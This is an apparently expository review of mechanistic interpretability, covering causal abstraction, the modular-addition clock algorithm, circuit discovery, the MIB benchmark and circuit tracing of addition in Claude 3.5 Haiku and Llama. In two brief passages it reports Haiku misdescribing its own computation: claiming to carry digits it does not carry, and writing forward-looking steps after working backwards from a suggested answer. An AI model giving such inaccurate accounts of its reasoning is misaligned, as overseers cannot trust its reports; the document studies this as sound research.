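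### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives this idea a mathematical form. It treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule that computes each variable from others. The network's variables are its activations, and there may be millions of them, while the algorithm has only a handful. The map, called an alignment, gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of activations and leaves out the rest. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing one of its variables always has the same result as making the corresponding change to that variable's group of activations.

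Researchers usually test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm with interchange interventions, which use two inputs, a base and a source. They run the algorithm on the source and record the value of one variable. Then they run it on the base with that variable fixed at the recorded value and compute the remaining steps as usual. They do the same in the network with the matching activations and compare the two outputs. The network half is ordinary activation patching, and the algorithm's output is an exact prediction of what the patched network should output.

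Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrate the test with the sum 17 + 25. The carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In the source, 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If the carry in the first sum is set to 0, the school algorithm gives 32. A researcher then copies the activations that supposedly hold the carry from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25. If the network also answers 32, that supports the map. Over a set *D* of base and source pairs (*b*, *c*), the score is the interchange intervention accuracy:

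$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,H_{X\leftarrow X(c)}(b) = N_{\Pi\leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\,\big]$$

*H* is the algorithm, *N* is the network, *X* is the variable and Π is the part of the network that the map assigns to *X*. The term in brackets is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

The test can distinguish between algorithms that have identical outputs. For example, a tiny network adapted from Geiger and colleagues finds the larger of two positive numbers. Its three hidden units compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁) and *x*₁ + *x*₂, and its output is half their sum. For the input (5, 3), the units' values are 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5.

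Two algorithms would give the right output for every input. One adds half the gap between the numbers to half their sum. The other uses the first two units to record which number is larger, then outputs that number. To test which one fits the network, we can copy the values of the first two units from a run on (2, 7), which are 0 and 5, into a run on (5, 3). The first algorithm predicts an output of 6.5. The second predicts 3, because the copied values mark the second number as larger. The network outputs ½(0 + 5 + 8) = 6.5, which matches the first algorithm.

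### Addition modulo 113

The best-known complete recovery of an algorithm comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised the training pairs and only much later became accurate on the others, a delay known as grokking.

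The algorithm they found resembles adding hours on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. These angles add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, the position of 3 o'clock. Because a full turn returns to the same position, there is no separate step of subtracting 12.

A network can represent an angle by its cosine and sine, and two standard identities then add the angles. With *w* = 30°:

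$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For 8, the cosine is −0.5 and the sine is −0.87. For 7, the cosine is −0.87 and the sine is −0.5. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. An angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock.

The network must still turn this angle into a score for each possible answer *c*. It uses cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is the right answer. A third identity expands this as

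$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The network has already computed the first factor in each product, and the second is a constant for each *c*, so one matrix multiplication produces all the scores. On the clock, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 positions, the closest wrong answer on a single clock scores 0.998, which is very near the right one. The network therefore adds up scores from several clocks whose hands move at different speeds. Suppose we add to the 12-hour clock a second one whose hand moves 150° per hour. The right answer now scores 2 and the best wrong answers score only 1, because positions that are close together on one clock are usually far apart on the other. The trained network uses five speeds, *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113 with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and its score for *c* is approximately

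$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where αₖ is the weight of each clock.

Each step of the algorithm also corresponds to a specific part of the network. The embedding matrix, which turns each number into a vector, supplies the sines and cosines of *a* and *b*. The attention layer and the MLP multiply and combine them into functions of *a* + *b*, and the matrices after the MLP compute the scores.

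### Evidence for the clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the weights using a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, the embedding matrix had substantial weight on only six, and later parts of the network used five of those. The matrix that leads from the MLP neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder had a norm below 0.55% of the whole. The predicted sines and cosines of *a* + *b* explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in the neurons' activations along those ten directions.

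This would be weak evidence on its own, because a network can contain regular patterns that do not affect its answers. The researchers therefore changed the network and measured its loss, the error that training tries to reduce:

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%.
- Keeping only the part of the MLP's activations that lies along the ten directions halved the loss. Removing that part instead raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers.
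- For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency was a good approximation. Replacing the activations of all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

The percentages make small changes in loss look large because the original loss was only 0.00000024. Even so, the results together are strong evidence that the part of the network the algorithm describes is enough to produce correct answers, and that the network fails without it.

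Knowing the algorithm also helped to explain the grokking. At each stage of training, the researchers measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies and how badly it did without them. They found that the clock mechanism formed gradually, between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly, but only afterwards, while the network was losing what it had memorised.

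*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures. However, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions networks without attention that add by other means.

### Finding a circuit by patching

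Researchers studying modular addition could examine every weight of a small network that did only that task. In a language model, researchers first have to find the parts that matter for a task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the general procedure as splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does and testing the proposals.

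The classic case is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It examined how the model completes a sentence that introduces two people and then repeats one of their names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". In 99.3% of such sentences, the model gives the name that occurs once a higher probability than the repeated name. A simple algorithm could do this by finding the names, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

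The study focused on attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, which copy information from some token positions to others. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. To find the important ones, the researchers prepared a second version of each sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. They then used path patching, which replaces what one head sends to one destination with what it sends there in the second version. If this sharply reduces the model's preference for "Mary", that connection matters.

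They started at the output and worked backwards. A few late heads, which they called name movers, had a large direct effect on the output. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. The researchers then patched the connections that determine where the name movers attend, and found four heads that reduce their attention to "John". Those four depend on earlier heads that detect the repeated name. The full circuit contains 26 heads in seven groups, and its main groups correspond to the three steps of the algorithm.

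Disabling a component can have little effect even when the model uses it, which complicates this kind of search. When the researchers disabled all the name movers at once, the preference for "Mary" dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the right name, "Mary", should cause mistakes. When an extra clause repeated "Mary", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% in the original sentences and 0.4% when the extra clause repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit, but the prediction is still a useful check on the proposed algorithm.

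### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also proposed three ways to score a circuit. Let *F*(*M*) be the full model's average preference for the right name, measured as the right name's score minus the other name's before the scores are converted to probabilities. Let *F*(*C*) be the same quantity when the circuit *C* works normally and every head outside it outputs its average over the three-name sentences.

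*Faithfulness* compares the two. The full model's preference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit recovered 87% of it.

A circuit can be faithful and still lack parts that the model uses. The smoke alarm with two detectors, either of which can set it off, is a simple example, since a diagram with one detector predicts correctly that smoke at both will sound the alarm. *Completeness* therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same components. For every set *K* of components in the circuit, this difference should be small:

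$$\big|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

There are too many sets to test them all. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst sets found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire preference. The circuit is therefore incomplete.

*Minimality* guards against unnecessary components. For each component *v*, there should be some set *K* whose removal makes *v* important, so that this quantity is large:

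$$\big|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)\big|$$

Every head in the circuit reached at least 1% of the model's original preference, which is a modest requirement.

A circuit can be faithful to the model and still omit parts that the model uses. A simpler circuit left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer, yet its preference for that answer was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the larger circuit's. Both circuits also describe only attention and not the MLPs. The researchers left them all running, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

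### Automated search

Path patching by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have automated it. Barez and colleagues describe three main approaches. ACDC, short for automatic circuit discovery, starts at the output and patches one connection at a time, deleting those whose effect falls below a threshold. The method is direct but needs a separate run of the model for every connection it tests.

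Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all the connections from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. For a connection that carries activation *h*, the estimate is

$$s \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\cdot\big(h^{\text{original}} - h^{\text{altered}}\big)$$

where *m* is the measure of behaviour, such as the preference for "Mary". Like a gradient over inputs, this can miss a large effect where the function is flat, so a refined version borrows the averaging used in integrated gradients.

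The third approach trains a mask that switches off as many connections as possible while preserving the behaviour. It tends to find smaller circuits, but they can depend on the random starting point and the training settings. Newer tools trace connections between learned features instead of whole attention heads, which has extended the approach to much larger models.

MIB compares these methods on language models with up to 8 billion parameters. It scores circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, by the share of the full model's behaviour that they recover:

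$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *N* is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component patched. A value of 1 means the circuit behaves like the full model. The benchmark averages the distance from 1 over all circuit sizes, so the best score is 0. Random circuits score about 0.7.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients scored between 0.01 and 0.04 across four models on the task with two names. The best score on difficult school science questions was 0.18. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark. Entrants improved some scores by combining several methods or discarding connections whose effects were inconsistent across examples, but no method scored best on every measure.

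MIB also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. The best method scored 0.81 at separating the circuit's connections from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Finding a set of connections that reproduces a behaviour therefore appears to be easier than finding the right set. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance.

### Does the circuit contain the algorithm's variables?

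A list of connections shows where a model performs a computation but not what the computation is. To identify the computation, the second half of MIB tests whether models contain particular variables. For each variable, a method selects part of an activation vector, and interchange interventions then test whether that part behaves as the variable does in the algorithm.

Distributed alignment search is the most successful of the original methods. It learns a rotation of the activation vector, so that a few of the rotated coordinates can represent the variable even if no single original coordinate does. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy, in per cent, for Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell shows the average over layers, followed by the accuracy at the best layer.

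| Variable | Learned rotation | Selected coordinates | Sparse autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 77 / 91 | 66 / 73 | 58 / 65 | 46 / 68 |
| Continent of a city | 75 / 83 | 68 / 80 | 64 / 72 | 53 / 62 |
| Country of a city | 58 / 64 | 53 / 59 | 50 / 57 | 47 / 53 |
| Carry in a two-digit sum | 54 / 65 | 47 / 58 | 38 / 55 | 35 / 45 |

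The evidence for the first variable is good. The model seems to compute the right answer's position in the list and then retrieve the letter at that position. The evidence for a carry variable is weak, although the model gets 96% of the additions right. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may not have one, or may represent it in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

In the competition, more flexible maps that also bend the activation space did better on some variables. The average score rose from 75% to 84% for the continent of a city, but did not improve for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible map can find a variable that the model does not contain, because the map has learned to compute it. The same can happen with probes. A high score from a simple map is therefore better evidence that the model contains the variable than an equal score from a complicated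 map.

The benchmark also discards the examples that the model gets wrong, so even a perfect score would leave its errors unexplained.

### Rewriting a network as a program

A more demanding standard is to write out what the network has learned as code that runs without the network. This idea predates the current field. Barez and colleagues recount that in the 1990s, researchers studied recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. They grouped the networks' internal states and rewrote the networks as finite-state machines, which have a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them.

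Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, automated this and also produced Python code. Their method, MIPS, trains a small recurrent network on a task and tries to convert its continuous internal states into integers or bits. It then builds a table of the next state and output for each combination of state and input, and searches for a short formula that reproduces the table.

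Binary addition shows why the algorithm inside a trained network can be recovered. A network that adds two binary numbers from right to left needs to store only whether there is a carry. With two possible carries and four possible pairs of digits, a table of every possible step has eight rows. Two formulas summarise the table. The output digit is 1 if an odd number of the three bits (the carry and the two digits) are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are.

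MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed when asked to write the code directly. Each program specifies the proposed algorithm exactly, and anyone can run it on new inputs. But correct answers do not prove that the network uses the same algorithm, since a programmer could write a correct program without looking at the network. The evidence that the two match comes from the table of internal states. The method also requires those states to fall into a manageable number of distinct values, a condition that may be hard to meet in a large language model.

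### Proving a bound on accuracy

Ablations and interchange interventions cover only the inputs tested. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses knowledge of a network's mechanism to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all inputs. The networks studied were small transformers, with one attention layer and no MLP, that output the largest number in a short list.

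The simplest proof is to run the network on every input and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but becomes impractical as the lists get longer. There are about 16.8 million lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and each additional number multiplies the total by 64.

Knowing the mechanism makes a shorter proof possible. These networks attend more strongly to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. A proof can therefore use the weights to calculate the least attention that the largest number could receive in any of a large group of lists, then check whether that is enough to give that number the highest score. If it is, the network answers every list in the group correctly. Otherwise, the proof counts the whole group as wrong, even though the network may answer most of its lists correctly, so the guaranteed minimum accuracy can be well below the true accuracy.

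Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies for proving lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter bounds. We can therefore measure an explanation by how much it shortens a proof and how much accuracy the proof still guarantees.

The main obstacle was noise in the trained weights, which deviate slightly from any simple mechanism and do so without a pattern that a proof could use. The proof must therefore cover the worst case, in which all the deviations increase the error, and in a deeper network these worst-case errors would accumulate from layer to layer. So far, the approach provides guarantees for small models and a demanding test for explanations, but no practical way to certify large models.

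### Why a complete trace explains little

A record of every multiplication and addition a network performs passes every test of faithfulness, because it is true, leaves nothing out and correctly predicts the effect of any intervention. Geiger and colleagues point out that, in this sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. If such a record were also a good explanation, we would not need interpretability research.

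The modular addition network has about 227,000 parameters, so a trace of one sum would list a similarly large number of operations. The trace would not show what the network does with any other pair of numbers, or why it needs five frequencies instead of one. The clock algorithm fits on half a page, covers all 12,769 pairs and explains what goes wrong if a frequency is missing. It can be this short and general because it is less exact than the trace, with its five cosines accounting for 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

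Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression for this reason. A good explanation uses regularities in the computation to describe many cases briefly. They add that compression is not enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't help anyone understand the contents. A person must also be able to use the shorter description to work out what the model will do.

A short algorithm can also hide errors. The three-step rule for choosing between "Mary" and "John" is easy to remember and apply, but it omits the backup heads and the heads that push towards the wrong name. Anyone who proposes such an algorithm should therefore report how much of the model's behaviour it fails to reproduce, and what happens when the parts it omits are removed from the model.

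## Do large language models run algorithms that people can read?

Interchange interventions can test an algorithm only after someone has proposed it, and a large language model may solve a problem in a way nobody would think of. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for finding a model's intermediate steps without first guessing what they are. It explains one output token on one prompt at a time.

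### Circuit tracing, step by step

The first step is to train a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the MLPs will output instead of rewriting activations at one place. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a^k$$

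Here *x*^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, *a*^ℓ holds the features' activations, and *ŷ*^ℓ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both wrong predictions and active features, so few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active on each token. Researchers label a feature mainly by reading the texts that activate it.

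Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model that keeps the original attention layers. Because this model only approximates the original, the researchers correct it for the prompt under study. They add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and they fix the attention patterns (how much each head reads from each position) at their values in the original model. The corrected model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but it may still respond to changes differently from the original model.

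The next step is to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors that the researchers added back, and the likely output tokens. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature *s* on a later feature *t* is a simple product:

$$E_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w* is the strength of the connection. The total input to *t* is the sum of the edges leading into it. If three features contribute 5, 2 and −1, the total is 6, and the first feature is the main reason that *t* is active.

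Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The method takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. If *A* is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

The first term covers direct connections, the second covers paths of two steps, and so on. Dropping the nodes with the least influence on the output usually makes the graph about ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, which makes the graph readable but also adds their own judgement.

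The graph describes the substitute model, so the last step is to test it on the original. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also connects Dallas directly to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Haiku therefore uses the intermediate step as well as the direct connection.

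These tests are coarser than the graphs. Researchers usually change whole groups of features, keep the attention patterns fixed, and choose the range of layers where the intervention has the largest effect. A successful test supports the main path in a graph but not each of its edges.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another path computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9. Together, the two results give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. This procedure works without carrying a 1 because the first path estimates the whole sum.

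Between the features for the inputs and those for the sum are features that work like entries in an addition table. One is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such a step. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers separately has an input of the form *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*). Suppose we want it to be active whenever the sum is 5. Then it must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

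$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)]$$

If both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one bracket on the right must be too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A general "sum is 5" feature therefore takes at least two steps.

Interventions on Haiku mostly agreed with the graph, and the two paths are well supported. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

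Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for the prompt that included this question showed the same kinds of features as before, not the school method Haiku described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. A model's account of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of the algorithm it uses.

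The addition-table features are also active when a sum is implied rather than written with a plus sign. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement of about 39 minutes started at minute 6, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model has a reusable procedure and has not just memorised the answers to written sums.

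### Heuristics and helices in other models

Two other studies of addition reach conclusions that seem incompatible. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the openly available language models Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

Activation patching revealed a circuit for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B that recovered 96% of the full model's performance. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and late MLPs were enough for correct answers. Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this neuron and others with different rules each make 158 slightly more likely. No single rule determines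 the answer, but their combined effect gives 158 the highest score.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. A neuron matched a rule when the prompts that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule predicted, so the labels are approximate. The study used only sums that the models got right.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that they use a form of the clock algorithm. In their account, each model represents a number *a* from 0 to 99 by its size and its position on four dials:

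$$B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big], \qquad T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

with one cosine and one sine for each *T*. A point that goes round a circle while also moving steadily in one direction traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a generalised helix. On the dial with ten positions, 36 is at 6. Turning it on by 59 takes it five full turns and nine more steps, to 5, which is the last digit of the sum.

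Researchers tested the helix by running GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patching in information about the right one. Patching in the whole activation raised the right answer's score by 8.3, and patching in only the nine numbers of the helix raised it by 7.2. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token, MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that helix into the answer.

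The central step is the weakest part of this account. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs combine the two helices with trigonometric identities, as in the modular addition network, but they could not isolate that calculation. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, so the clock may be only one of several methods that Llama uses.

### Do these accounts disagree?

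Both studies included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models cannot explain the whole difference between their conclusions. Both also found that the MLPs in the middle and late layers perform most of the computation. The studies differ mainly in how they describe that computation, and both descriptions can be true of the same neuron. For example, a neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 follows a heuristic, and its activation is also a wave with period 10.

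Ameisen and colleagues make much the same connection. They found features in Haiku that match the heuristics, and traced how simple ones feed into more precise ones. They also regard the estimate and the last digit as low- and high-precision versions of the clock method. Some of Haiku's features, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, are not well described as waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fitted waves also achieved only about 75% of the performance of GPT-J's real neuron activations. The helix is therefore a good but incomplete summary of the arithmetic.

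In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that the accounts are compatible. They found 28 neurons in one MLP of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that layer, that help add numbers in several tasks. The neurons fall into separate groups, and each group computes the sum on a dial with a different number of positions. The explanation includes both a small set of neurons with simple patterns and the rotating dials.

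The main test used questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the circle on which it represents the months. When the researchers patched activations from "6+8=" into questions about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Patching in the opposite direction made it output the plain sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month.

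Knowing the algorithm also helped explain mistakes. When Llama got a question about months wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October, patching showed that in 63% of the interventions it had the correct sum but failed to convert it to a month. However, changing the dials alone did not easily change an answer. The researchers had to make the signal ten times stronger, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

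Researchers still disagree about what counts as an "algorithm". Nikankin and colleagues reserve the word for one robust procedure, like the addition taught in school. GPT-J gets only 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 right, so it does not carry out such a procedure reliably. But estimating the size of a sum, finding its last digit and combining the two is a sequence of steps that people can read and test, so it counts as a generating algorithm. Haiku uses this algorithm to add 36 and 59. Many features contribute to the computation, which combines an approximate size with an exact last digit.

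Other models and longer sums may need a different explanation. When a model writes a ten-digit answer one digit at a time, a rough estimate is not precise enough, and each digit may depend on a carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) used probes on Qwen3-4B and suggests that the model computes digit sums and carries at the same time. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) also used probes, and could read carries in three-digit sums with nearly 100% accuracy by layer 19. Probes are weaker evidence than interventions, which *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) used to find separate circuits for different digit positions.

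A model can learn to carry if its training encourages it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model trained to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. The model represents the incoming carry at that space. The paper suggests that large language models rely on heuristics because their training data never forced them to carry systematically. If so, the evidence from Haiku and Llama shows what those models learned but not what transformers can learn.

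### How much of a model do the graphs cover?

Addition is easy to study because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature is active. Interpretability methods capture less of what models do on other tasks. Ameisen and colleagues tested the uncorrected replacement model for an 18-layer research model on varied text, and its most likely next token matched the original model's 50% of the time. They excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, which made the test harder than one on ordinary text.

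The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku. This error appears in a graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no explanation of their own. When researchers asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software, it refused. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how Haiku had recognised the request. Unusual prompts like this often matter for safety.

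Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they say that even these examples show only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Correct predictions on one prompt don't guarantee that the substitute works the same way as the model. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so predictions about nearby steps are more reliable than predictions about a long chain of them.

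The graphs also don't show why attention heads read from particular positions. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that features marking the correct answer promoted "B", but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. In July 2025, Anthropic announced a method in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* for explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding these explanations to the graphs.

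Independent replications have partly succeeded. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to GPT-2 small, and its replacement model matched 59% of tokens. The test prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that favour years later than the one in the prompt.

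Goodfire found features that favour large numbers, but the most influential one hardly depended on the starting year. It could promote 62 even after a starting year of 90. Another feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. The features were relevant to the task, but they divided the computation differently from the neurons. The study built its graph from a single prompt and described a hand-picked set of features, so it can't show how often this happens.

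Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the state-capital study on Llama 3.1 8B using the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder. They also found small groups of neurons that represent steps such as going from a city to its state, and they could change the answer by steering those neurons. This makes it less likely that the intermediate step is an artifact of the transcoder. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit-Tracer*, released an open-source library for the method, which should lead to more replications, though two of its four authors also worked on the original.

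### Training a model to be readable

Making the original model easier to read also avoids the errors of a substitute. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are exactly zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so people can follow the circuit for a simple task connection by connection. Barez and colleagues class weight-sparse training as interpretability by design.

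Making a model's weights sparser makes its circuits easier to read but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, compared with about 8 billion in Llama 3.1 8B. A readable small model explains a large one already in use only if researchers can establish that the two compute in the same way. For now, weight-sparse training is mainly useful for studying what a readable circuit looks like.

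### Answers longer than one token

An attribution graph explains one token, but a model may write thousands of tokens while working on a problem. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can hold intermediate results. A graph for the final answer treats the earlier text as given. It can show that the model copied a number from the previous line, but explaining how the model produced that number takes another graph.

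A single graph can still reveal some planning. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed these features there and activated one for "green", they changed the probable last word. The same intervention at other positions had no effect. They found such features in about half the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model did not plan or the transcoder missed the plan.

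They also found a case in which the written steps were misleading. Haiku started from a suggested answer to a problem and worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value that would lead to it. The written steps looked like an ordinary forward calculation.

Tracing a long answer in this way would take a lot of work. When the method succeeds, an experienced researcher needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture in one graph. At that rate, tracing every token of a 1,000-token answer would take at least 1,000 hours, and the researcher would still have to work out how the graphs fit together. Many tokens are routine and need no graph, but the researcher needs some idea of where the important steps are to choose which tokens to trace.

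## Can people read the procedure behind an object that an AI system made?

When a model's answer is a mathematical construction, people often want to understand the construction rather than the network, and they can study it without looking at the network's activations. They may want to know whether the object is correct, what procedure builds it, or how the system found it. Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others. For example, a computer can check a long list of points in seconds even if nobody knows a rule that generates them, and someone who knows the rule may still not know how the system found it.

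### Searching for programs instead of objects

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for short programs that build mathematical objects. Its best-known results concern cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors, each a list of *n* numbers chosen from 0, 1 and 2, in which no three vectors add up to zero modulo 3 in every position.

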